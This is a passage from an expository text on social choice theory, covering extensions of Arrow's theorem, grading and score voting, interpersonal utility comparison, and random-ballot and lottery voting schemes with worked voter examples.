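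In *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2012), Elchanan Mossel extended this result to any number of options and to rules that favour some options over others. Such rules may instead come close to fixing much of the ranking in advance. The result applies when inconsistent rankings are rare enough, and that threshold doesn't depend on the number of voters, so adding voters doesn't avoid the result.

Majority voting does about as well as possible. Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz proved that none of the three-option rules Kalai considered can do noticeably better than 91.2% if every voter has only a small influence.

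A theorem by Eric Maskin, which Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly generalised in 2000, supports majority voting without assuming random rankings. It applies when the number of voters is odd and each may hold any ranking from a fixed list, without ties. It concerns rules that meet Pareto and independence, treat voters alike and apply the same test to every ordered pair of options. If any such rule always gives a consistent ranking, majority voting does too. This is because a majority cycle can occur only if the list allows some three options to be ranked A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. When all three rankings are allowed, every such rule fails to give a consistent ranking for some combination of voters' rankings.

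Maskin's work on independence showed that the Borda count succeeds with exactly those three rankings, but it does so only because it requires more support to rank A above B than to rank B above A.

### Tullock's claim

Gordon Tullock, Buchanan's co-author, argued in *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem* (1967) that Arrow's result was mathematically correct but had little practical importance. He imagined a large number of voters whose favourite points are spread over a map. A site near the centre may lose to another, but only to one close by, because voters are split almost evenly on either side of it. Majority votes therefore tend to lead towards the centre, and any cycles there involve differences too small to matter. The conflict in the three-village example is so severe partly because there are only three villages.

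The election data support Tullock's conclusion for large electorates, but not necessarily his explanation, since elections offer a few parties or candidates instead of every point on a map. His argument is less convincing for a legislature that divides money, because each member would most like to give everything to his or her own district, so the members' favourite divisions are not spread around a centre. The argument also offers little reassurance for a small committee with many options.

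The rarity of cycles, even in large elections, shows only that comparing candidates in pairs by majority vote would usually work. Hardly any public elections do this. Barbaro and Kurella found that the party that would have beaten every other came first in only 68% of parliamentary elections under plurality rule and 61% under proportional representation, although proportional representation is not meant to pick a single winner. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election, which was meant to pick one, their data suggest that Vicente Fox won although he would have lost to each of his main rivals individually.

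*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) concludes that instant-runoff voting almost always elects the Condorcet winner and avoids spoilers. One exception was the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Andy Montroll would have beaten Bob Kiss head-to-head by 4,067 votes to 3,477 and Kurt Wright by 4,597 to 3,668, but he finished third and Kiss won. There was no cycle among the three, so pairwise majority voting would have given a consistent ranking with Montroll first. The city's voters later repealed instant-runoff voting.

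## Strength of preference and comparison between people

Every rule discussed so far uses only rankings, which leave out how strongly people hold their preferences. The Borda count treats the positions of the options as some indication of this strength, but voters could also report it directly.

Voters can grade each option with a word or mark from an ordered list, such as Excellent, Good and Poor. Grades show roughly where each option stands, but not how far apart two options are, because the gap between Excellent and Good may differ from the gap between Good and Poor.

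Cardinal utilities measure the distances between options, but only on one person's scale. Suppose Ann's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0. Economists usually take this to mean that she is indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so 30, 22 and 10 would describe her preferences equally well.

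Ann's choices among gambles cannot show whether she cares more about getting A than Bob does, because she would make the same choices if all her utilities were ten times larger. To add her utilities to Bob's, we also need a way to compare the strength of their preferences.

### Median grading

Suppose the 100 voters grade the options on a scale of Excellent, Very good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and Terrible:

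| Voters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Excellent | Acceptable | Poor |
| 30 | Terrible | Excellent | Poor |
| 25 | Good | Terrible | Excellent |
| Median grade | Good | Acceptable | Poor |

These grades imply the same rankings as before, so pairwise majorities still form a cycle. Median grading instead ranks the options by their middle grades, which gives the order A, B, C.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once they refer to grades instead of rankings. Suppose the number of voters is odd and at least three. The rule accepts any combination of grades, and the result is always a consistent ranking because every median lies on the same ordered list. If everyone grades x above y, then more than half the voters grade y at or above its median and x above that, so x has the higher median. The medians of x and y depend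 only on the grades those two receive. Nobody is a dictator, because if one voter grades x Good and y Poor while all the others do the reverse, y wins.

The restated independence condition is weaker than Arrow's. It requires the group's order of A and B to stay the same only if everyone's grades for A and B stay the same, whereas Arrow's requires this whenever everyone's order of the two stays the same. If the 45 voters raise B from Acceptable to Very good, B's median rises to Very good and B overtakes A, which Arrow's condition forbids because no individual ranking has changed.

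Score voting, in which voters give each option a number and the highest average wins, also meets the restated conditions. Approval voting is the version with only two scores, 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. A voter with only two scores cannot strictly rank three options, so approval voting omits some of the order that a ranking would record.

With only two grades, the option with the highest average also wins every pairwise majority comparison of grades, ties aside, because each voter who grades x above y adds exactly one point to x's lead over y. *The Paradox of Grading Systems* shows that the two winners can differ when there are more than two grades.

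Median grading can depart much further from majority opinion. Suppose 50 of 101 voters grade x Excellent and y Very good, and another 50 grade x Poor and y Terrible. The last voter grades x Acceptable and y Good. The medians are Acceptable for x and Good for y, so y wins although 100 of the 101 voters prefer x.

### The need for a common language

In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) developed median grading into a voting method called majority judgment. With an even number of grades, the method uses the lower of the two middle grades as the median. If two options have the same median, it removes one copy of that grade from each and compares the new medians, repeating until they differ.

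Balinski and Laraki distinguish a grade from a utility. A wine judge may dislike a wine and still give it a high grade for its merits. But the judges must share a "common language", so that a grade means the same thing whoever awards it. If all the judges convert their grades to a new scale by the same rule, the median grade is converted by that rule too. Balinski and Laraki prove that if each judge may use a different rule, no grading method that meets their basic requirements can always keep the competitors in the same order. They call this result Arrow's impossibility.

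Morreau's *Grading in Groups* (2016) shows how grades can mislead when graders have different standards. Mr. Easy gives a B for scores as low as 60%, while Ms. Measly requires at least 85% for a B and may give a D for 65%. Jack and Jill take two tests, one graded by Easy and the other by Measly. Jack scores 63% with Easy and 88% with Measly, and gets two Bs. Jill scores 89% and 64%, and gets a B and a D. Jack gets better grades even though Jill has the higher average score, 76.5% to his 75.5%.

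Morreau then considers the extreme case, in which whoever combines the grades knows nothing about where each grader sets the boundaries between them. He assumes that the underlying judgements of merit can be arbitrarily fine and have no highest or lowest value. Any two sets of grades that imply the same rankings are then compatible with the same judgements of merit, so the grades carry no more information than the rankings. In the example with 100 voters, raising B from Acceptable to Very good might mean that the 45 voters think better of B, or only that they use "Very good" more freely.

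He calls a grading rule sound if its ranking must agree with the graders' collective view of merit, whatever judgements could lie behind their grades. His theorem concerns rules that handle every ranking of at least three options, always compare every pair, meet the Pareto condition and have no dictator. If the graders' thresholds could be anything, no such rule is sound. This holds however we combine the underlying judgements, as long as we compare two options only by judgements about those two. A sound rule would have to give the same result for all sets of grades that imply the same rankings. It would then be a social welfare function that meets all of Arrow's conditions, which is impossible.

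Median grading still satisfies the restated conditions in this case, but its ranking may not reflect what the voters collectively think. How serious this is depends on the group. A panel of experts can discuss difficult cases and agree on standards before grading, while an electorate has few such opportunities. Morreau suggests that voters' differences might cancel out if their thresholds are scattered around a common norm. His theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that nothing is known about the thresholds.

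Morreau is more optimistic in the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University. He reports a jury theorem for grading, according to which, under realistic assumptions, groups that grade can reach right decisions where ignorance and prejudice would lead majorities to wrong ones. Like Condorcet's jury theorem, it applies only when there is a correct answer.

### Sen's theorem on cardinal utility

Numbers seem to offer more than grades because they measure how much better one option is than another. Suppose one person scores A at 1 and B at 0, and another scores A at 0 and B at 0.6. The totals are 1 for A and 0.6 for B. But if the two people's scales are unrelated, we can multiply the second person's numbers by ten without misrepresenting their preferences. B then wins by 6 to 1.

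Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this problem extends beyond addition. He replaced each person's ranking with a utility function Uᵢ, which assigns a number to every option. If utilities are cardinal but not comparable between people, the collective ordering must stay the same whenever we replace each Uᵢ with aᵢUᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive and both numbers can differ from person to person. With at least three options and finitely many people, no rule can satisfy both this requirement and Arrow's conditions restated for utilities.

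A single pair of options gives no information about strength of preference. If someone prefers x to y, we can always choose aᵢ and bᵢ so that x has utility 1 and y has utility 0. If someone is indifferent, we can set both to 0. So if each person orders x and y the same way in two profiles, we can give x and y the same utilities in both. Independence then requires the group to order x and y the same way in both, so the rule depends only on rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

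With a third option, we could learn something about how strong a person's preferences are. If Ann puts B 60% of the way from C to A, that remains true however we rescale her numbers. But a rule that used this fact to compare A with B would violate independence, because it would depend on her opinion of C.

### Sums and the worst-off person

Once we can compare people's utilities, the restated conditions become compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions two important possibilities, classical utilitarianism and the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle. A utilitarian rule ranks options by the sum of everyone's utilities. A Rawlsian rule ranks them by the position of the worst-off person, although Rawls measured position by goods such as rights and income instead of utility.

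| Option | Ann | Bob | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The utilitarian rule chooses A and the Rawlsian rule chooses B. Both rules compare two options using only people's utilities for those two, and neither has a dictator. Under the Rawlsian rule, the worst-off person may decide a particular comparison, but who is worst off depends on the options.

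The two rules need different comparisons between people. The utilitarian rule requires comparing one person's gain with the other's loss, but not knowing whether Bob is better off than Ann. If we add 10 to both of Bob's numbers, the sums become 19 for A and 18 for B, so the utilitarian rule still chooses A. The lowest numbers become 9 for A and 4 for B, so the Rawlsian rule switches to A. The Rawlsian rule requires knowing only who is worse off, not the sizes of gains and losses. If we instead replace every number in the original table with its square root, the Rawlsian rule still chooses B, but the sums become 3 for A and 4 for B, so the utilitarian rule switches to B.

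### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for weighted sums that does not start from utilitarianism. It concerns preferences over lotteries, such as a 50% chance of A and a 50% chance of B, and has three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.
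- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function W of its own.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b for some constants a₁, …, aₙ and b. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, the weights a₁, …, aₙ can all be chosen to be positive.

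By the third premise, W depends only on people's expected utilities. If we toss a fair coin to decide which of two lotteries to run, each person's expected utility is the average of its values in the two lotteries. By the second premise, the same is true of W. A function that always preserves averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. In the example where the first person's utilities for A and B are 1 and 0 and the second person's are 0 and 0.6, equal weights favour A by 1 to 0.6. Doubling the second person's weight makes B win by 1.2 to 1. Both choices of weights satisfy Harsanyi's premises, and "equal" weights have no meaning until the two scales are in a common unit. The theorem also takes people's preferences as given, so the weights can change when preferences do. It therefore doesn't provide a rule for all profiles and doesn't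 conflict with Sen's result.

Sen objected that utilities derived from gambles reflect people's attitudes to risk, so a sum of them need not measure total well-being. The economist Peter Diamond rejected the second premise. Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single kidney, and the group is indifferent about who gets it. If the group follows expected utility theory, it must also be indifferent between giving the kidney to Ann outright and tossing a coin for it, although only the coin toss gives Bob a chance.

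### Whether comparisons have any meaning

Arrow's original objection was that no fact determines how much of one person's satisfaction outweighs another's. One reply is that people make such comparisons all the time, for example when they judge that a starving man gains more from a meal than a well-fed man loses by giving it up. Often a rough comparison is enough. In the example with two people, A has the larger total unless one unit on the second person's scale is worth more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67, units on the first person's. We can choose A if we are confident that the ratio is below 1.67.

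Another reply is that the common scale is a matter of fairness. Score voting gives every voter the same range, say 0 to 10, so that each has the same power to affect the totals, however strongly they feel. This defense doesn't require measuring anyone's feelings. But the totals then don't show which option does people the most good, since a voter with a mild preference and one whose livelihood is at stake may both give 10 to one option and 0 to the other.

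Grades require less agreement than utilities do. Morreau doubts whether we can make utilities comparable between people, but points out that committees and expert panels routinely regulate how their members use words.

### Exaggeration

If five judges give a competitor 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, the average is 6.2 and the median is 6. The judge who gave 9 can raise the average to 6.4 by giving 10, but cannot raise the median. Balinski and Laraki prove that averages offer the most opportunity for this kind of manipulation. Under median grading, a judge who wants the final grade to be as close as possible to the one they think is right never gains by reporting a different grade.

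Voters usually care more about who wins than about the final grades. Suppose three voters grade x Very good, Acceptable and Acceptable, and grade y Good, Excellent and Poor. The medians are Acceptable for x and Good for y, so y wins. The first voter prefers x and can make x win by lowering y to Poor. Balinski and Laraki concede that no grading method prevents this entirely. The median limits such manipulation because this voter can lower y's final grade but cannot also raise x's.

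Changing the form of the ballot cannot remove the incentive to vote strategically, because Gibbard's version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers scores and grades as well as rankings. Under score voting, a voter who cares only about who wins often has reason to give every option either the maximum or the minimum score. If everyone does so, score voting becomes equivalent to approval voting.

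### When a new option changes the scores

Score voting satisfies the restated independence condition only in the sense that the order of two options can't change while their scores stay the same. But voters may change those scores when another option joins or leaves the list. Suppose the voters in the original example give their first choice 10 points, their second 5 and their last 0. A gets 575 points, B 525 and C 400, so A wins. If B withdraws and the scores for A and C stay the same, A still wins. But if voters again use the full range, the 30 who ranked B first raise C from 5 to 10, and the 25 who ranked C first lower A from 5 to 0. C now wins by 550 to 450, which makes B a spoiler even though nobody has changed their mind about A and C.

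The same effect can occur with median grading. If voters grade their preferred remaining option Excellent and the other Terrible, C receives 55 grades of Excellent and beats A.

Balinski and Laraki reply that grades, unlike satisfaction with a result, don't depend on who else is running. Morreau quotes their example of the French presidential election of 2002. Left-wing voters would have hated to see Jacques Chirac defeat Lionel Jospin, but they were delighted when Chirac beat Jean-Marie Le Pen in the second round. Yet they would probably have graded Chirac Acceptable or Poor against any opponent. The 2007 paper proposes a ballot that encourages voters to grade this way by asking how well suited each candidate is to the duties of the office, with answers from Exceptional to Incompetent.

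The reply works for voters who answer the question honestly. But a left-wing voter who wanted above all to stop Le Pen would have had a reason to grade Chirac Excellent in the second round, whatever she thought of him. Balinski and Laraki suggest that judges avoid the extremes. In a wine competition they used as a test in 2006, 97% of the grades fell within three of the five levels. This is weak evidence about elections, because wine judges normally have less at stake in the result than voters do. How often spoilers would return depends on how voters behave, which cannot be determined from Arrow's theorem or the restated conditions.

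### What Arrow said in 2012

Arrow discussed this alternative late in life, in the Center for Election Science's *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*. The blog Least Evil (2012) describes the Center as the leading advocacy group for approval voting, so the interviewers were not neutral. Arrow said that ballots on which voters sort candidates into classes such as "very good" and "bad" reflect a way of thinking "which is not included in my theorem". He was "a little inclined to think" that a score system with three or four classes was probably the best, though he worried about manipulation. He considered approval voting a little too coarse.

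Arrow was expressing a tentative preference for a kind of ballot that he had left out of his framework. He was not withdrawing the theorem, which still holds for rankings. Supporting a few broad classes also does not commit anyone to adding up utilities, which he had rejected in 1951.

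## Drawing one ballot at random

Grades and scores escape Arrow's theorem by asking voters for more than a ranking. A group can also escape it by keeping the rankings and letting chance help decide the result. Each profile then determines the odds of each result instead of one collective ordering, so the rule is not a social welfare function and the theorem does not apply.

Most elections already use some chance, because officials usually settle ties by lot. Suppose two people choose between two options and each wants a different one. Brandt (2017) points out in *Rolling the Dice* that without chance, no rule can pick a winner while treating both people alike and both options alike. The rules in this section use chance even when there is no tie.

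### Odds in place of a winner

A social decision scheme is a rule that assigns each option a probability for every profile, with the probabilities adding up to 1. A chance device then picks the winner. The scheme is still a function because the same ballots always give the same probabilities, even though the winner can vary.

The simplest fair scheme is random ballot. Officials put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and adopt its first choice. In the original example of a cycle, 45 voters rank A > B > C, 30 rank B > C > A, and 25 rank C > A > B, so A wins with probability 45%, B with 30% and C with 25%. Theorists often call this method random dictatorship, because the voter whose ballot is drawn decides alone.

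To compare random ballot with a social welfare function, suppose the group adopts the whole ranking on the ballot it draws. Each of Arrow's conditions then has a natural counterpart:

- Unrestricted domain holds because officials can draw a ballot from any profile.
- Collective ordering holds because every ranking that can come out of the hat is some voter's own, so it is complete and contains no cycle.
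- Pareto holds because if everyone prefers x to y, every ballot in the hat has x above y.
- Independence holds because the probability that x ranks above y equals the share of voters who prefer x to y, which depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, because each of the 100 voters has only a 1% chance of deciding.

In the example, A ranks above B with a probability of 70%, B above C with 75%, and C above A with 55%. These probabilities are compatible, but pairwise majority voting turns each one into a certainty, which produces the cycle. The probabilities add up to 200% because each voter agrees with exactly two of the three comparisons. Sprumont (2025) notes in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament* that when voters have consistent rankings, three such shares always add up to between 100% and 200%. Three certainties would add up to 300%,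 which is outside that range.

Under random ballot, the ranking of a third option can still change which of two others is more likely to win, because the independence condition covers the order of those two but not their chances of coming first. Suppose again that everyone puts B last, so that 45 voters rank A, C, B and 55 rank C, A, B. The probability that A ranks above C stays at 45%, as independence requires. But C's chance of winning rises from 25% to 55%, while A's stays at 45%.

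### Power as a probability

Under Arrow's conditions, one person has all the power. In *Preference aggregation with randomized social orderings*, Barberà and Sonnenschein (1978) studied how a rule can distribute power when it can use chance. Their rules assign a lottery over collective rankings to each profile and must satisfy probabilistic versions of Pareto and independence. A group's power over a pair (x, y) is the probability that x ranks above y when every member prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Without chance, power is either 0 or 1, and the decisive groups are those with power 1.

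Both steps in the proof of Arrow's theorem carry over. Suppose that no ranking contains ties, and that members of a group G rank x, y, z while everyone else ranks y, z, x. Everyone prefers y to z, so y is certain to rank above z. Whenever x ranks above y, it must therefore rank above z too, so G's power over (x, z) is at least as great as its power over (x, y). As in the earlier proof, similar steps lead through all the ordered pairs and back to the first without G's power ever falling, so G has the same power over every pair.

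The second step splits a group in two. In the original example, any ranking with B above C must also have A above C, which only the first 45 voters want, or B above A, which only the next 30 want. Only these 75 voters prefer B to C, so their power as a group cannot exceed the power of the 45 plus the power of the 30. Theorists call this property subadditivity. If power can only be 0 or 1, this is the splitting step in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

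Subadditivity alone permits strange rules. With three options, a group could rank x above y for certain if everyone prefers x, and give each side an even chance whenever people disagree. These probabilities never require an inconsistent ranking. If everyone agrees only that x is above z, a coin toss can decide whether y goes at the top or the bottom. Under this rule, one voter opposed by 99 others has a power of one half, the same as the 99.

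McLennan (1980), in *Randomized preference aggregation*, showed that no such rules exist when there are at least six options. Power is then additive, meaning that a group's power is the sum of its members' powers. Each person has a fixed weight, the weights add up to 1, and the probability that x ranks above y is the total weight of the people who prefer x. The rule orders each pair as if it had drawn one voter at random, with the weights as probabilities.

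A profile with six options shows why. Divide the population into three groups with the following rankings:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | V, W, u, U, v, w |
| 2 | U, W, v, V, u, w |
| 3 | U, V, w, W, u, v |

Only group 1 prefers u to U, only group 2 prefers v to V, and only group 3 prefers w to W. But everyone prefers U to v and V to u. A collective ranking that puts u above U and v above V would therefore contain a cycle from u to U to v to V and back to u. Any two of the three groups' wishes conflict in this way, so at most one can be met, and the powers of the three groups add up to at most 1.

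The powers of the three groups also add up to at least 1. Groups 1 and 2 together prevail whenever group 3 does not, so their joint power is 1 minus the power of group 3, and by subadditivity it cannot exceed the sum of their separate powers. The three powers therefore add up to exactly 1, and the joint power of groups 1 and 2 equals the sum of their separate powers. With five options or fewer, no such profile exists, and versions of the coin-tossing rule still work.

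A dictator in Arrow's sense is a voter with a weight of 1. A rule that uses chance can assign other weights, but if it must treat all voters alike, their weights are equal and the odds for each pair of options are the same as under random ballot.

### Choosing from more than two options

In Arrow's framework, the group's ranking of each pair determines what it chooses from a larger set, but under random ballot the odds for each pair don't determine the odds for three options. Sprumont shows this with an example like this one. Suppose half the voters rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and random ballot picks A or C. If instead half rank A, C, B and half rank B, C, A, every pair again splits evenly, but random ballot picks A or B.

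Pattanaik and Peleg (1986), in *Distribution of Power under Stochastic Social Choice Rules*, therefore studied rules that give odds for every set of available options. They imposed three conditions:

- Under independence, the odds for a set depend only on how people rank the options in that set.
- Under Pareto, y has no chance if x is available and everyone prefers x to y.
- Under regularity, adding options to a set never raises the chance of an option that was already there.

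Random ballot meets all three. In the original example, when B joins A and C, A's chance of winning stays at 45% and C's falls from 55% to 25%.

Pattanaik and Peleg proved that, with at least four options and rankings without ties, almost no other rule meets these conditions. For every set that leaves out at least one option, the rule must be a weighted random dictatorship, in which each person has a fixed weight and an option's chance is the total weight of the people who like it best in that set. McLennan's theorem needed six options, but this one requires independence for sets of every size, not just for pairs.

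The result also covers the complete set of options if there are at least two more options than people. Then at least two options, say y and z, are nobody's favourite. If the group leaves out z, only people's favourites have any chance. By regularity, adding z back cannot raise the chance of any other option, so z is the only non-favourite that could have a chance. The same argument with y left out shows that z has none either. The favourites' chances therefore add up to 1, and since none can exceed its weight, each equals its weight.

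Pattanaik and Peleg did not consider this an impossibility result, arguing that it is not at all clear that random dictatorship is objectionable in the way ordinary dictatorship is. *Distribution of coalitional power in randomized multi-valued social choice* derives additive weights from the same three conditions even when the group can be indifferent, so that a rule may return several tied options.

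A stronger consistency condition leads back to a dictator. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the relative odds of two options should not depend on what else is available, at least when no choice between two options is certain. Random ballot violates this condition, because the odds of A against C are 45 to 25 when B is available and 45 to 55 when it isn't. In *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, Pattanaik and Barrett considered a model in which individuals' choices are also probabilistic. If both individual and group choices satisfy Luce's condition and regularity, then the chance versions of independence and unanimity imply that one person's probabilities always become the group's. Random ballot avoids this result only because it violates Luce's condition.

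### Gibbard's theorem on lotteries

Resistance to strategic voting is another argument for random ballot. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) defined a social decision scheme as strategy-proof if no voter can ever raise their expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever utilities lie behind that ranking. Random ballot meets this definition. A voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins, so the voter should put their real favourite first.

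Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof scheme is a mixture of schemes of two kinds. Under a unilateral scheme, only one fixed person's ballot affects the outcome. Under a duple scheme, only two fixed options can win. To run a mixture, the group picks one of these schemes at random, with fixed odds, and applies it to the ballots.

In one of his examples, the group draws two options from a hat and holds a majority vote between them. In the original cycle, each option has one chance in three of winning, because each beats one of its two rivals. Nobody gains by misreporting, since only how each voter ranks the two drawn options matters. But if the group adds option D from the earlier example, which every voter ranks just below B, there is one chance in six that the draw produces C and D. D then wins by 75 to 25, although all 100 voters prefer B to D.

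The economist Hugo Sonnenschein showed that if there are at least three options and such an option must never win, every strategy-proof scheme is a mixture of dictatorships. The proof is short given Gibbard's theorem. No duple scheme can be part of the mixture, because everyone might prefer a third option to the two that can win. That leaves unilateral schemes. Suppose only Ann's ballot counts and she prefers x to y. If everyone else preferred x too, y would have no chance. The other ballots don't count, so y has no chance whatever the others prefer. The same is true of every option except Ann's favourite, so her favourite always wins.

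If the scheme must also treat voters alike, the weights must be equal, which leaves only random ballot, as Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015) note in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*. Without chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem left only a fixed dictator, so chance makes it possible to divide power equally. But Gibbard thought his result was bad news. It rules out any strategy-proof scheme that first identifies the best options in some reasonable way and then uses chance to choose among them. He called the mixtures that remain "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions.

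Ties on the ballots cause a further difficulty, because the voter drawn may have several favourites. The usual remedy is to draw the voters in a random order. The first keeps only her favourites, the second keeps his favourites among those, and so on. This method is still strategy-proof, but it can produce a lottery that nobody wants. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four voters:

| Voter | Ranking |
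|---|---|
| 1 | a and c tied, then b, then d |
| 2 | b and d tied, then a, then c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

If voter 1 comes first and voter 4 second, c wins, because voter 1 narrows the choice to a and c and voter 4 prefers c. Over all possible orders, a and b each win with probability 5/12, and c and d each with probability 1/12. Yet all four voters would be better off tossing a coin between a and b. Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four voters and four options, no extension of random ballot that treats all voters alike and all options alike can always avoid such lotteries and remain strategy-proof, even in a much weaker sense.

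### When somebody computes the draw

Computers usually generate "random" numbers by calculation. If a calculation picks the voter, the group may not have escaped Arrow's theorem, depending on what goes into the calculation.

Suppose the ballots themselves determine whose ranking the group adopts. Each of the six rankings without ties gets a number from 1 to 6, in the order ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA. The numbers on all 100 ballots are added up, and the last two digits of the total identify the deciding voter, with 00 standing for voter 100. In the original example, the total is 45 × 1 + 30 × 4 + 25 × 5 = 290, so voter 90 decides. If the voters are numbered in the order of the three blocks, voter 90 ranks C, A, B, and the group places C above A.

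Suppose that 11 of the 45 voters who rank A, B, C move B to last place. The total rises to 301, so voter 1 decides, and the group now places A above C. No voter has changed their order of A and C, so the rule violates independence. A more complicated formula would only make such reversals harder to predict. Any formula of this kind gives one ranking for each profile, so by Arrow's theorem it must violate independence somewhere unless it makes someone a dictator.

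Officials could also draw a voter's number before the vote and keep it in a sealed envelope. If the number is 37, the group will adopt voter 37's ranking whatever anyone else prefers. Voter 37 is then already a dictator in Arrow's sense, even if nobody knows it.

*A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions in an easily approached limit* (Sewell, 2025) proposes a method between these two. Each voter writes a ranking and a secret number of, say, six digits on the ballot. A computer adds the numbers, keeps the last six digits of the sum, and uses them to start a program that picks a voter. The program always picks the same voter from the same ballots, so anyone can check the result. The method uses the secret numbers as well as the rankings, so Sewell doesn't claim to have refuted Arrow.

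The method is fair only while people don't know the numbers. If all but one voter reveal theirs, the last can try different numbers until he finds one that makes the program pick him. Sewell therefore assumes that at least two voters keep their numbers secret. Someone who knew every number could name the dictator in advance, as could someone who had looked inside the envelope.

With 100 voters, random ballot is a lottery over 100 dictatorships, because one voter's ranking prevails over everyone else's whichever ballot is drawn. It is fair only in that every voter has the same chance of being drawn. People who think a fair procedure should give everyone equal chances can accept it, but those who think the result itself must take account of everyone's preferences have no more reason to accept it than an ordinary dictatorship.

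### Lottery voting

In *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (1984), the American legal scholar Akhil Amar proposed a lottery for electing legislatures. Citizens would vote in local districts as they do now, but officials would then draw one ballot at random in each district to choose the winner. Every ballot would have an equal chance of being drawn, so a candidate with 60% of the vote would have a 60% chance of winning.

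His main concern was minorities that lose in every district. Suppose two parties have 60% and 40% of the vote in each of 100 districts. Under plurality rule, the larger party wins all 100 seats. Under lottery voting, it wins 60 on average and the smaller party wins 40. The numbers would vary between elections, but the smaller party would win a majority of seats less than 2% of the time. Amar (1995), in *Lottery Voting*, accepts that a single district may produce an odd result, and relies on the law of averages to make the whole legislature more representative.

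Amar saw another advantage in letting voters define the groups to be represented. American courts had tried to protect minorities that the political process shut out, but judges first had to decide which groups deserved protection. Under lottery voting, libertarians or socialists would also gain seats in proportion to their numbers, without a judge having to recognise them as a minority.

District boundaries would also matter less. If turnout is the same everywhere, a party's expected share of the seats equals its share of the national vote, however its supporters are spread across districts. An extra vote raises a candidate's chances by the same amount in a one-sided district as in a close one.

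The political philosopher Ben Saunders used lottery voting in 2010 to argue that political equality doesn't require majority rule. Every voter has the same chance of deciding the outcome, so the procedure is democratic and treats people as equals, yet the majority doesn't always win. Saunders concluded that anyone who defends majority rule needs an argument beyond equality. Sprumont also regards lotteries as more than a way to break ties. He suggests that even if a majority prefers one option, it may make sense to choose the other with a probability equal to its share of support.

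Random ballot has a drawback when the group has only one decision to make. In Brandt's example, two of three voters prefer a to b. Majority voting satisfies two thirds of them. Under random ballot, each of the two has a 2/3 chance of getting a and the third has a 1/3 chance of getting b, so the average chance of satisfaction is only 5/9. Random ballot can also choose an option that most people oppose, and Brandt warns that they may resist it. The problem doesn't arise if the group is dividing something, such as a budget, because it can use the probabilities as shares.

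Amar thought that lottery voting was workable only for choosing representatives, who would then make the policy decisions. This leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because the representatives still need a rule for choosing among policies, and their votes can form a cycle just as anyone else's can. Sewell, who recommends random ballot for electing parliaments, likewise says that he knows of no solution to the tyranny of the majority within them.

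### The compromise that almost never wins

Suppose 100 voters have the following rankings:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | A | C | B |
| 49 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

C is the Condorcet winner, beating both A and B by 51 to 49, and nobody ranks it last. Random ballot chooses it only 2% of the time because the drawn voter's second choice never counts. Plurality rule and instant-runoff voting also fail to elect C here, so the problem comes partly from relying on first choices. The Borda count elects C, with 102 points to A's 100 and B's 98. A lottery can also favor compromise candidates. Maximal lotteries, which are based on majority margins, would choose C with certainty.

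The lottery may even be worse than C for everyone. Suppose the voters in the two large blocks give their favourite a utility of 1, their last choice 0 and C 0.9. Random ballot gives them an expected utility of 0.49 + 0.02 × 0.9, or about 0.51, whereas C gives them 0.9 for certain. The other two voters want C, so all 100 would prefer to adopt it without a draw. The same is true whenever both blocks value C at more than 0.5.

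Gibbard used a similar example to prove a second corollary. A strategy-proof scheme must have a fixed dictator if it covers at least three options and never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer a different lottery. So with three or more options, no scheme can guarantee equal chances, honest voting and agreed compromises all at once.

The 100 voters could agree to put C first, which would make C certain to win. But any A supporter who broke the agreement would move one percentage point of probability from C to A, which she prefers. This is true however many of the others keep to the agreement, and the same applies to supporters of B. Random ballot therefore gives each voter a reason to vote honestly even when all of them would gain from a compromise.

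Drawing one ballot at random can also elect an extreme candidate. If one voter in 100 ranks a candidate first and all the others rank him last, he still has a 1% chance of winning. One such member would have little influence in a large legislature, but the risk is much more serious when electing a president. The group could exclude candidates with less than 5% of first choices, but then supporters of a candidate with 4% would have a reason to vote for someone else. By Sonnenschein's corollary, any rule other than random dictatorship must either give up strategy-proofness or sometimes select an option when everyone prefers another.

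Policies could also change often even if nobody's opinion did. If the voters in the original example drew a ballot every year, the result would differ from the previous year's about 65% of the time. Buchanan might have welcomed this rotation, since over many years each group would get its way in proportion to its size. But like the rotation he defended, it suits only decisions that are easy to reverse.

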